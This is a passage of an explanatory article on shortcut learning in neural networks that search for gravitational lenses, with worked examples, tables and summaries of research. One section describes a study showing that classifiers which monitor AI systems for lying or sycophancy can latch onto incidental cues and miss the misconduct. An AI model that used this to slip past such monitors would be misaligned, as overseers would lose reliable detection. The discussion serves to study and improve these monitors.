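| an elliptical | 97.5% | 50% |
| an arc | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| both | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| either | 95.1% | 50% |

The galaxy rule now classifies every image as a lens and is right half the time. The posterior probability of a lens is 0.95 for an elliptical with an arc and 0.10 for one without, so the best rule depends entirely on the arc. Set A contains no images of arcs without ellipticals, so it provides no information about that case.

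This helps explain why Jacobs and colleagues required high enough scores from both groups of networks. If one group had learned the best rule for set A and the other the best rule for set B, an object would need both an arc and an elliptical galaxy to pass. Real networks respond to more than two cues and may not learn the best rule.

Set B also gives a posterior of exactly zero to an arc without an elliptical, because every training lens has one. That would exclude every lens whose deflector is a disc galaxy. If a tenth of the training lenses had disc deflectors with equally visible arcs, this posterior would rise to about 0.65.

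### When the galaxy rule is the best one

A network that learned the galaxy rule from set B would have found the most accurate rule for its training images. Neither more images of the same kind nor a more powerful network would help if these were the only cues. The rule is a shortcut because the training images differ from the objects that astronomers want to sort.

Whether the galaxy rule is best depends on what an elliptical without a visible arc usually turns out to be in the training set. Let $m$ be the share of lenses with no visible arc, $e$ the share of non-lenses with an elliptical, and $t$ the share of non-lenses with an arc-like feature. With equal classes and an elliptical in every lens, the galaxy rule is best when

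$$m > e\,(1-t) .$$

In the example, $m$ is 0.10 and $t$ is 0.05, so the galaxy rule is best when fewer than 10.5 percent of the non-lenses contain ellipticals. Above that share, the best rule also requires an arc.

Arcs may be visible in fewer than 90 percent of the training lenses. In a blind test for the 2018 search, two of the astronomers graded a mixture of real and simulated images. They gave 51 percent of the simulated high-redshift lenses the lowest grade, "not a lens", although the simulation software had classed them as detectable. If a network could detect no more than the astronomers, the arc rule would be right only 72 percent of the time on set B, and the galaxy rule would still be right 97.5 percent of the time. But the networks may detect more, because they use the original brightness measurements, while people look at display images that show a narrower range. Jacobs and colleagues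 suspected that their training set contained too many lenses that no expert would recognise.

The equal classes matter as well. An elliptical is 20 times as common among the example's lenses as among its non-lenses, which is close to the sixteenfold increase in the odds estimated earlier for massive galaxies in Euclid images. So in this example the training set barely exaggerates the galaxy's value as evidence. The larger distortion is in the starting odds, which are even in the training set but thousands to one against a lens in the sky. (A training set can also exaggerate the evidence: if only 1 percent of the non-lenses had ellipticals, the factor would be 100.)

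Some searches use unequal classes. *Strong Lens Discoveries in DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys DR10* (2025) describes a training set of 1,372 lenses and 134,182 non-lenses, a ratio of about 1 to 100. At that ratio, with the example's other numbers unchanged, the probability that an elliptical without an arc is a lens falls from 0.68 to 0.02. For an elliptical with an arc, the probability is still above one half, at 0.78, so the most accurate rule calls an image a lens only when both cues are present. The galaxy rule would be right 95 percent of the time, which is worse than calling every image a non-lens (99 percent).

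### How many ellipticals later searches include

*The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C*, by Lines and colleagues, describes two general ways to choose non-lenses. One is to collect random galaxies, usually selected in much the same way as the deflectors. The other is to collect objects easily mistaken for lenses, known as hard negatives. Many recent training sets combine the two and include a large group of unlensed ellipticals.

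Vincken, Rojas and colleagues (2026) used about 11,000 non-lenses for the Euclid lens finder in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink*. About 2,700 were luminous red galaxies that also served as deflectors in the simulated lenses. As with set A, their reasoning is that a network that sees similar galaxies with and without lensing should learn to separate the lensing from the galaxy's structure. The other non-lenses included 2,300 spirals but only about 250 mergers and 60 ring galaxies, because labelled examples of mergers and rings are scarce.

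Cañameras, Schuldt and colleagues (2020), in *HOLISMOKES*, searched images from Pan-STARRS, a survey of the northern sky. Their 90,000 non-lens examples were 30 percent massive luminous red galaxies, 20 percent face-on spirals and 32 percent random galaxies. Most of the rest were smooth galaxies and false positives from earlier networks. *Reducing False Positives in Strong-Lens Searches with Generalized-Mean Consensus of Machine-Learning Ensembles* (2026) reports that, for the Kilo-Degree Survey, 30,000 of 45,000 non-lens examples were the same luminous red galaxies that acted as deflectors.

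The last column below combines these shares with the example's other numbers. It shows how the choice of non-lenses changes the best answer for an elliptical without an arc, but does not describe the scores of real networks.

| Training set | Share of non-lenses that are ellipticals | Posterior for an elliptical without an arc |
|---|---|---|
| Set B in the example | 5% | 0.68 |
| Euclid (AstroVink) | about 25% | 0.30 |
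| Pan-STARRS | 30% | 0.26 |
| Kilo-Degree Survey | 67% | 0.14 |
| Set A | 100% | 0.10 |

The shares for the three surveys count only the luminous red galaxies that the researchers added deliberately. The surveys' other non-lenses probably include more ellipticals, which would lower the posteriors further. All three posteriors are already below 0.5, so the galaxy rule would not be the best one for any of these mixtures under the example's assumptions.

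The ellipticals also need to resemble the deflectors. Cañameras and colleagues accepted only simulated lenses with Einstein radii above 1.5 arcseconds, which limited the deflectors to very massive galaxies. They tried typical luminous red galaxies as non-lenses, but most of these were less massive than the deflectors. A network could then have used the galaxy's size or brightness to predict the label, even though both classes contained ellipticals. The final mixture used galaxies from the massive end of the range.

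Other searches choose their ellipticals differently. *Discovering Strong Gravitational Lenses in the Dark Energy Survey* (2025) puts them in a separate class, "Red Spheroids", with other classes for spirals, rings and other non-lenses. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AgileLens* (2026) balances ellipticals against spirals, even though spiral arms were the more common false positives. Fogliardi and colleagues used 13,000 objects that earlier networks had flagged and people had rejected. This method can catch ellipticals that fool a network even if nobody has identified ellipticals as a problem beforehand. However, one of the five networks in Euclid's first search had no luminous red galaxies among its labelled non-lenses.

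### Why accuracy can hide the value of arcs

In set B, the posterior is 0.997 for an elliptical with an arc and 0.68 for an elliptical without one. A network that had learned these probabilities would rank the first far above the second, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag both. Its accuracy would then be 97.5 percent, the same as that of a network that ignored arcs.

The two networks behave differently when the threshold rises to 0.9. The network that had learned the full posterior would flag only ellipticals with arcs. Its false positive rate would fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and its recall from 100 to 90 percent. This would be a large improvement for a search among millions of galaxies, but accuracy on the balanced training set would drop to 94.9 percent. A network that used only the galaxy would give every elliptical the same score, about 0.95, so no threshold could separate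 those with arcs from those without.

The AUC, the ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used, is only slightly lower for the galaxy alone (0.975) than for the full posterior (0.996). In most pairs of a lens and a non-lens, the non-lens has no elliptical, so the galaxy is enough to rank the pair correctly.

The training loss is more sensitive than accuracy. With the logarithmic loss described earlier, the lowest possible average on set B is 0.26 using only the arc, 0.10 using only the galaxy, and 0.055 using both. Training therefore rewards a network for using the arc as well as the galaxy, even when accuracy does not improve. But a network may not reach the lowest possible loss, and Cañameras and colleagues warn that an uncalibrated network's score is not the probability that its answer is correct.

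*HOLISMOKES – XI. Evaluation of supervised neural networks for strong-lens searches* (2023) gives a real example of how a network can have a good AUC but a bad ranking. The researchers kept the network design and the simulated lenses fixed and changed only the non-lenses. They then tested each network on 189 known lenses and lens candidates and on 70,910 non-lenses, all from a survey with the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. The last column gives the share of the 189 that each network found when the threshold allowed at most ten false positives.

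| Non-lenses used in training | AUC | Recall with at most ten false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random galaxies | 0.983 | 0% |
| Spirals only | 0.614 | 0% |
| Spirals and luminous red galaxies | 0.898 | 20.6% |
| Spirals, luminous red galaxies, compact groups and random galaxies | 0.956 | 44.4% |

The network trained with random galaxies had the highest AUC of the four but was useless at the strict thresholds a search needs. The spirals-only set is an extreme version of set B, because the presence of an elliptical galaxy predicts the label almost perfectly. Adding luminous red galaxies to the spirals greatly improved the results, as the two-cue example suggests.

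These results do not prove that the weaker networks relied on the galaxy. A network trained with only spirals as non-lenses may fail on many other kinds of object, and the test did not count errors on ellipticals separately. The researchers also obtained an AUC of 0.989 and zero recall at ten false positives with the four-part mixture of non-lenses, after changing only how they selected the simulated lenses. Poor ranking among the highest-scoring images can therefore result from the choice of lens examples as well as non-lens examples.

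## Which cue a network learns when either would do

In the two-cue example, the elliptical and the arc predicted the label to different degrees, and the best rule followed from the numbers. Suppose instead that every training lens has both a large elliptical and a visible arc, and that no non-lens has either. A network could then classify every training image correctly by looking for the elliptical, the arc, or both together, and all three rules fit the labels equally well. Which rule it learns depends on the cues, the network, and how training changes the weights.

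*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a cue. Predictivity, which the two-cue example measured, is how reliably the cue indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input. When two cues are equally predictive, the network relies on the more available one. Sometimes it relies on the more available cue even when that cue is less predictive.

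### Simple cues against complicated ones

A cue's availability depends partly on how simply a network can compute it. Ordinary training tends to find simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. This usually helps, because simple rules often work on new images. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that the bias can be extreme.

The researchers joined two small pictures of equal size into one image. One class paired a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class almost perfectly, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 percent accuracy. The researchers trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 joined images, then shuffled one half at a time among the test images to remove its link to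 the label. Shuffling the photographs did not change the accuracy of any network, while shuffling the digits reduced all four to chance.

The digits were also white strokes on black, so the networks may have relied on them for their contrast rather than their simplicity. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data in which each cue was a single number. For the simple cue, one threshold separated the classes. For the complicated cues, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so a classifier needed several thresholds. Networks relied entirely on the simple cue, even when it appeared alongside 249 complicated ones. They still did so when the simple cue was right only 95 percent of the time and the complicated ones were always right. Their accuracy stopped at about 95 percent, although the same networks reached 100 percent without the simple cue.

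Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used artificial or partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They give a definition and show that the bias occurs in networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than any lens finder.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which of several visual cues networks learn. Their images showed simple shapes on a black background. In the training set, colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so each predicted the label perfectly. The test images combined these cues differently, so a network that had learned colour, for instance, would label a small blue triangle by its colour and not by its size or shape.

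The researchers also estimated how complicated each cue was by finding the smallest network of one type that could learn it with less than 1 percent error on the training images:

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The researchers trained three kinds of network, and all three relied most on colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer labelled test images almost entirely by colour, and their labels matched the other cues only at the chance rate of one in three. The convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. Training from ten random starting points gave much the same result. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size became the main one.

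Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. Networks relied most on ethnicity, but their results on the three cues, however combined, did not seem to explain their perfect accuracy on new faces with the same combinations of cues as in training. The researchers suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

### Area and contrast

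Hermann and colleagues varied availability more directly. In their basic experiment, each input contained two numerical cues, and they multiplied one by a constant before giving it to the network. They compared the trained network with the statistically best classifier, since some reliance on a weaker cue can be correct. When they multiplied a cue that was right 85 percent of the time by 64, networks relied too much on it and too little on one that was right 90 percent of the time. Adding layers increased this bias. Networks without the usual nonlinear step between layers, such as setting negative sums to zero, showed relatively little bias.

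They also derived an approximate rule for very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. If $a$ is the multiplier and $\mu$ measures how far apart the two classes lie on a cue, relative to its spread, then the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2 .$$

A cue that is right 90 percent of the time has $\mu$ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has $\mu$ = 1.04. Under this approximation, a multiplier of about 1.24 is enough for the less predictive cue to have more influence.

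Making an object larger in an image works somewhat like using a larger multiplier, because the same information appears in more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used the colour of each shape as a cue. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle even when the square predicted the label better.

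The effect also appeared in more natural pictures of birds against land or water. Networks trained to identify the bird made fewer mistakes on unusual backgrounds when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Hermann and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which a shape matched one label and a texture across the whole image matched another. As the texture became fainter, networks classified more often by shape.

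A cue's availability can depend partly on its predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which strengthening a shortcut's correlation with the correct label raised its measured availability. Choosing non-lenses that make the foreground galaxy more predictive could therefore also make a network learn that cue sooner.

### Why learning one cue slows the next

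Timing matters because of the way training corrects errors. Take the loss described earlier, known as cross-entropy, and let $y$ be 1 for a lens and 0 for a non-lens. As before, $z$ is the network's final total and $p$ is its score. The gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as a weight changes, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}$$

for any weight $w$ in the network. Gradient descent changes each weight by a small multiple of this quantity, in the direction that lowers the loss. The first factor, $p-y$, is the error on the image, and every weight shares it. The second factor is how much the weight affects the total.

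At the start of training, the score is near 0.5 and the error is large, so the weights for both cues begin to change. The weights for the more available cue affect the score more, so they change faster. Soon that cue is enough to bring the scores close to the labels, and the error becomes small on every image that contains it. The same error multiplies the gradient for the other cue, so the network also learns that cue more slowly, even though it is as informative as before.

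Suppose a very small model has only two weights:

$$z = w_g\,g + w_a\,a .$$

For every lens, the galaxy cue $g$ is 1 and the arc cue $a$ is 0.2. For every non-lens, they are −1 and −0.2. Both cues are perfect guides to the label, but the arc is a fifth as strong. Start both weights at zero, average the gradient over the two classes, and use a step size of 1. The last column shows what happens to the arc weight if the galaxy cue is absent from the data:

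| Updates | Error with both cues | Arc weight with both cues | Arc weight without the galaxy cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 6.55 |

The first update is the same with or without the galaxy cue, because the error is 0.5 either way. After 100 updates, the arc weight is about seven times smaller when the galaxy cue is present. Doubling it would take about 10,000 updates, because the total grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of updates.

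After 100 updates, the model gives a score of 0.986 to an elliptical without an arc ($g$ = 1, $a$ = −0.2) and 0.014 to an arc without an elliptical. It has learned something about arcs, but not enough to outweigh the galaxy cue.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They focused mainly on how often each cue appears. A cue present in more training images contributes to more updates and can reduce the error before rarer cues have had much effect. Their proofs assume that a straight boundary can separate the classes.

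*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory by proving that strengthening one cue reduces a network's final response to a weaker one, provided the network learns the two together. The proof covers two cues and very wide networks, whose behaviour is easier to analyse. In an accompanying experiment, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When they shifted the two classes slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network stopped using vertical position and relied on horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of limiting overfitting did not change this.

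A network may keep using a shortcut even after long training, although gradient starvation might suggest that it would eventually turn to the better cue. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes an experiment in which one cue was always right and the other, a shortcut with larger numerical values, failed on some training examples. The trained model used the shortcut where it worked and memorised the exceptions. Its training loss was around one billionth, so training had not stopped too early. The paper attributes the result to a known tendency of cross-entropy training to favour the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. A cue with larger values can provide a wide margin with small weights.

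As noted earlier, a network can lower its loss by using the arc as well as the galaxy. But by the time it could learn to use the arc, the remaining reduction in loss may be too small to matter, and a network that can memorise its training images can get that reduction without the arc.

A network may also detect a cue in its early layers but not use it to classify the image. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compared networks trained with and without a spurious correlation. Shallow layers contributed to the shortcut mostly by encoding the spurious cue, and deep layers mostly by losing the intended one. If lens finders behave the same way, filters that respond to arcs would not prove that arcs affect the score.

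### Convolutional networks, transformers and earlier training

Euclid's search used both convolutional networks and a transformer, and one design may be less prone to shortcuts than the other. To compare designs, Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white square of four by four pixels to each training image, in a different place for each class. They used four standard collections of small images and measured how much accuracy fell when the test images lacked the squares. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, transformers the most, and fully connected networks were in between. High learning rates, which make each update larger, increased the loss of accuracy in all three.

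The square's position carried the information, and convolutional networks are poorly suited to using position. Their advantage may therefore not extend to a cue such as a smooth, bright galaxy, which looks much the same wherever it appears. A shorter paper with the same title by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) partly supports this reading. Transformers without the usual information about where each patch lies came much closer to convolutional networks in its results, although its abstract describes those transformers as especially dependent on shortcuts.

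Other comparisons found less difference between designs. The order of cues was similar across all three designs that Scimeca and colleagues tested. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) filtered photographs to keep only the spatial frequencies, or scales of detail, that mattered most for each class. ResNet-18 recognised 66 percent of complete images of window screens and 94 percent of the filtered ones. Another convolutional network and a vision transformer behaved similarly. Window screens were the only class to pass the strictest test, so the result is evidence that both convolutional networks and transformers can learn such a shortcut, but little evidence of how often they do.

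Geirhos and colleagues' cat with elephant skin belongs to a line of work that concluded that convolutional networks favour texture over shape. Such tests make the two cues conflict, so the network has to follow one. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured the effect. They found instead that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods substantially reduced this reliance. Networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, while those for medical images put more weight on colour and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A ranking of cues from photographs may therefore not apply to galaxies.

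Earlier training can also affect which cue a network learns. Many classifiers start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *DiagViB-6* (2021) tested networks on reporting an object's position when other cues offered shortcuts, and only the network that had started from ImageNet took them. The researchers think this network had learned to disregard position because ImageNet labels rarely depend on it. Similarly, a lens finder that started from a network trained to sort galaxies by type would already have an easy way to recognise an elliptical, and might have discarded some of the faint detail that reveals an arc.

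### A prediction for galaxies and arcs

Together, these experiments suggest that when a bright, central, extended galaxy and a faint, thin arc predict the label equally well, the network should learn the galaxy first and the arc slowly or not at all. This prediction is based on experiments with other kinds of image, not on measurements of any lens finder.

A galaxy that outshines the sky out to 1.5 arcseconds from its centre covers about 700 of the 10,000 pixels in a Euclid search image, while an arc spanning half a ring at the median Einstein radius covers about 53. In a model with one weight per pixel, all starting at zero, a group of pixels adds to the score after the first update in proportion to the number of pixels times the square of their brightness. If the galaxy's pixels are three times as bright as the arc's, the galaxy's contribution would be about 120 times the arc's, even if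 the arc fell on the same pixels in every lens. In practice the arc's position varies from lens to lens while the galaxy stays in the centre, which would widen the gap.

The galaxy is also simpler to recognise than the arc. Its colour and size, the two simplest cues in the test by Scimeca and colleagues, set it apart from most other objects. Recognising an arc depends on its shape and its orientation relative to the galaxy's centre.

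The galaxy's advantage over the arc is probably smaller in a real lens finder. A convolutional filter like the one described earlier gives zero over smooth light and a strong response to a thin line, so brightness in the image is a poor guide to what later layers receive. Many pipelines also compress the range of brightness before training. In colour images, the arc is often a blue patch beside a red galaxy, and colour is easy to learn. Flaws in the simulated arcs could also make them easier to learn, but the network would then be learning the flaws instead of the lensing.

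The prediction applies only when recognising the galaxy reduces the error on the training set. In Jacobs and colleagues' set A, every non-lens contains an elliptical, so recognising one leaves the error at 0.5 and does not weaken the gradient for learning the arc. Set B carries the risk that the network learns the galaxy instead. A few unlensed ellipticals among its non-lenses would produce large errors in a network that had done so, but a network with enough capacity might memorise them instead of learning the arc.

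### One strength number for each cue

These experiments compared a few cues at a time. In August 2026, researchers published a much larger set of comparisons between text features, and found that they could predict which feature a network would learn in most cases from a single number for each feature.

The first experiments used pairs of cues, such as language and code. One class contained computer code with Spanish text, and the other contained English prose, so a classifier could separate the two by language or by the presence of code. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules give opposite answers, the classifier classified by language.

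The researchers used 37 features, including jargon, emotional tone, capital letters, a planted random string, harmful advice, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim). These produced 663 usable pairs. They trained on each pair in both arrangements, which made 1,326 contests. For example, Spanish went with code in one arrangement and with prose in the other. One language model wrote the passages and another checked that each had the intended features.

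The classifiers were based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and took two main forms. One was a fine-tuned model, in which all the weights are adjusted until the model gives the right label. The other was a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a weighted sum of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a passage. The main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage.

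For each contest, the researchers measured how strongly the classifier favoured one feature over the other in log odds, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. They then gave every feature a strength $s$, chosen so that

$$\text{preference for } i \text{ over } j \approx s_i - s_j .$$

The difference between two features' strengths predicts which will win, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. A difference of 4 corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. As a test, the researchers left out each pair in turn and predicted its winner from strengths calculated on the other pairs. They were right for 92.4 percent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 percent with probes. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third.

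Features that affect the whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Making the weaker feature more extreme did not help much. For example, when every sentence in a passage became an obvious lie, the probe could still label the passage by its unemotional tone. Across all the features that could be intensified, the average shift in log odds was 3.7 for fine-tuned classifiers and 0.22 for probes, but in many contests the stronger feature won by 5 to 20.

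For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it moved the averaged activations. This resembles the effect of area in images, since a feature in every sentence contributes to the average throughout the text. Strength was harder to predict for fine-tuning, where a single planted word or string could be much stronger than its effect on the activations suggested. A feature's strength for probes was only weakly related to its strength for fine-tuning.

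Ranking features by a single number has other limits. For some pairs of features, the one the model learned depended on how they were combined in training. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hesitant, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were close in strength, about 40 percent of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. The rankings were also less reliable when six features competed at once.

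The researchers report that people designed the experiments, but an AI system ran most of them and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They are most concerned about the process that generated the passages, which they only spot-checked. They estimate around an 80 percent chance that the overall account is right, and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

If the main result holds, it matters for classifiers that monitor AI systems for misconduct. If all the available examples of sycophancy come from conversations in which the user is seeking reassurance, a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise that kind of user and miss sycophancy towards anyone else. Like astronomers who simulate lenses, developers who generate artificial examples of misconduct risk training a classifier to recognise the process that made the examples.

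Lying and sycophancy are weak features, so almost any accompanying feature could be stronger, which makes such errors more likely. Naming the intended feature in the instructions usually moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it but hardly affected probes, so a fine-tuned monitor may be easier to correct. In a larger model with 27 billion weights, the safety-related features were stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmful advice. These comparisons are also a severe test, because the two features coincided perfectly in training, whereas real datasets usually contain some exceptions.

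### Text features and galaxy images

The strengths from the text experiments do not apply to galaxies. They describe particular features in language models already trained on large amounts of text, and they changed with the training method even there. A lens finder may start with random weights or with weights trained on other images, so different cues could be easy for it to extract. The instructions that helped fine-tuned language models have no equivalent in a network that receives only pixels.

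The researchers could also write text with almost any combination of two features. For lenses, the two test cases are an elliptical galaxy without an arc, which is common and has a clear label, and an arc with no visible deflector, whose correct label may be unclear.

A similar ranking might exist for astronomical cues such as a galaxy's size, its colour, a nearby companion and an arc, but researchers would have to measure it for each kind of network and training method. The planted words are a reason not to assume the result, because they show that a network can sometimes learn a cue that occupies very little of the input instead of the other cues available.

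## Why the shortcut fails on harder negatives

Suppose a network has learned the galaxy rule from set B. How well it does on a test then depends on which non-lenses the test contains:

1. The rule flags every image with a large elliptical, whether or not there is an arc.
2. Easy negatives, such as objects picked at random from a survey, mostly contain no large elliptical, so the rule is right about them.
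3. Unlensed ellipticals are hard negatives that do contain one, and the rule is wrong about all of them.
4. The rule's errors therefore all fall on non-lenses with ellipticals, and its overall score depends on how many of these the test contains.

The claim about easy negatives depends on the catalogue, because in one limited to red, massive galaxies, even a randomly chosen non-lens usually contains an elliptical. The claim about the rule is also simplified. A real network might flag 30 percent of unlensed ellipticals and 1 percent of other non-lenses. If ellipticals made up 5 percent of the non-lenses, they would still account for about 60 percent of the network's false positives.

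### Adding up the subgroups

Divide the non-lenses in a test into subgroups, such as those with and without an elliptical. Let $q_k$ be the share of the non-lenses that belong to subgroup $k$, and $f_k$ the false positive rate within that subgroup. The overall false positive rate is

$$f = \sum_k q_k f_k .$$

In the two-cue example, the galaxy rule flags every non-lens that has an elliptical and none of the rest. Only 5 percent of the non-lenses have one, so the false-positive rate is 5 percent. If every non-lens in the test has one, the rate is 100 percent. The next table gives the accuracy of three rules as the share of non-lenses with an elliptical rises, with equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses in each test.

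| Share of non-lenses with an elliptical | Galaxy rule | Arc rule | Both cues required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 75% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The galaxy rule's AUC falls from 0.975, the best of the three, to 0.5, which is no better than chance, even though the network has not changed. The arc rule's AUC stays the same because arc-like features are equally common among all non-lenses in this example.

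An overall false positive rate can also hide large differences between networks. If ellipticals make up 5 percent of the negatives, the galaxy rule and the arc rule both have an overall false positive rate of 5 percent. Among the ellipticals alone, the rate is 100 percent for the galaxy rule and 5 percent for the arc rule.

Medical researchers know this problem as the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* traces the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent a test's performance if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* cites evidence that a test's specificity, which is one minus its false positive rate, varies with the other conditions that people without the disease have. A test that separates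 patients from healthy volunteers may be much worse at separating them from people who have a different illness with similar symptoms.

*Systematic comparison of neural networks used in discovering strong gravitational lenses* (2024) describes how several teams tested their lens-finding networks on each other's images from a Subaru telescope survey. Each network beat the others on lenses and non-lenses from the same population as its training set, but all performed about equally well on real lenses and non-lenses. A team that tests its network only on non-lenses like those in its training set is therefore likely to overestimate it.

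### A million objects

The errors matter much more in survey searches, because lenses are so rare. If one object in 10,000 is a lens, a million objects include 100 lenses and 999,900 non-lenses. The example's other numbers stay the same.

| Flag the object if it has | Lenses flagged | Non-lenses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| an elliptical | 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| an arc or something like one | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
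| both | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% |

The galaxy rule selects every lens, but it also selects 50,000 other objects. The arc rule is no more precise, because in the example arc-like features are as common among non-lenses as elliptical galaxies are. Requiring both cues removes 95 percent of the false positives but misses ten lenses.

Jacobs and colleagues found in their 2018 search that one person could inspect about 3,000 images an hour. At that speed, checking the galaxy rule's list would take 17 hours. If the rule flagged 5 percent of the 68 million objects in the latest Euclid search, the list would have 3.4 million entries, and checking it would take more than 1,100 hours.

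Even a much better network would produce too many false positives across a whole survey. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce 300,000 in the Dark Energy Survey, hundreds of times the number of lenses they expected to find. They therefore searched only 1.1 million objects with colours like those of their simulated lenses, less than 0.5 percent of the catalogue.

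A cut like this uses up the information in the galaxy cue. Reduce the example's million objects to those with a large elliptical, and 100 lenses and 49,995 non-lenses remain. The base rate has risen from 0.01 to 0.2 percent. The galaxy rule flags every remaining object, so its precision is also 0.2 percent, the same as picking objects at random. The arc rule now reaches 3.5 percent, because the cut has removed the spirals and other arc-like objects without an elliptical. (Real cuts are less clean. They let some spirals through, and a network could still use size or brightness to favour the heavier ellipticals, which lens more often.)

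Published base rates for strong lenses differ widely, partly because researchers count different objects. *Identification of Galaxy-Galaxy Strong Lens Candidates* (2023) puts the rate at about one in 100,000 for ground-based surveys. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine B* reports one in 150 among galaxies with high velocity dispersions. *The revolution in strong lensing discoveries from Euclid* (2025) gives roughly one in 10,000 for "massive galaxies", which is hard to reconcile with one in 150 unless that category includes much lighter galaxies. A rule that flags every galaxy in a group has a precision equal to the base rate in that group.

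### Hard negatives with a deflector, and hard negatives with arcs

Unlensed ellipticals resemble the foreground galaxy in a lens, while other non-lenses contain something that resembles an arc. *AstroVink* (Vincken, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) lists ring galaxies, spiral arms, chance alignments of unrelated galaxies, and the tidal tails that merging galaxies pull out of each other. These objects expose a different shortcut, flagging anything thin and curved without checking whether it could be a lensed image.

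In the two-cue example, we can infer little about the result of one test from the result of the other. Each test below pairs the example's lenses with an equal number of non-lenses of one kind.

| Non-lenses in the test | Galaxy rule | Arc rule | Both cues required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlensed ellipticals, 5% with an arc-like feature | 50% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Spirals with clear arms | 100% | 45% | 95% |
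| Ellipticals beside an arc-like neighbour | 50% | 45% | 45% |

The galaxy rule gets a perfect score against spirals, since none of those images contains an elliptical galaxy. A team that tested only on spirals would conclude that its network was excellent. The arc rule does well on unlensed ellipticals and worse than chance on spirals.

Even a network that requires both cues fails when a non-lens has both, such as an elliptical with an unrelated blue galaxy next to it. To reject that object, the network has to use the geometry of lensing. Arcs curve around the deflector, and a lensed source usually produces a second image, called a counter-image, on the opposite side.

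Real searches have run into this gap. The researchers behind *Identification of Galaxy-Galaxy Strong Lens Candidates* took 20,574 galaxies, added simulated lensed light to make 40,000 positive examples, and used the same galaxies unaltered for 40,000 negatives. The foreground galaxy could not predict the label. When they ran a first version of the network on 11 million objects, false positives still dominated the top of the ranking. The researchers sorted the main types into six classes:

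- streaks from moving objects
- crowded fields of stars
- diffuse blue galaxies near red objects
- disturbed or merging galaxies
- spirals with active star formation
- edge-on blue galaxies near red objects

A plain elliptical galaxy is not among them. We would expect this if the matched pairs had kept the network from learning the galaxy shortcut but left it poorly prepared for everything else.

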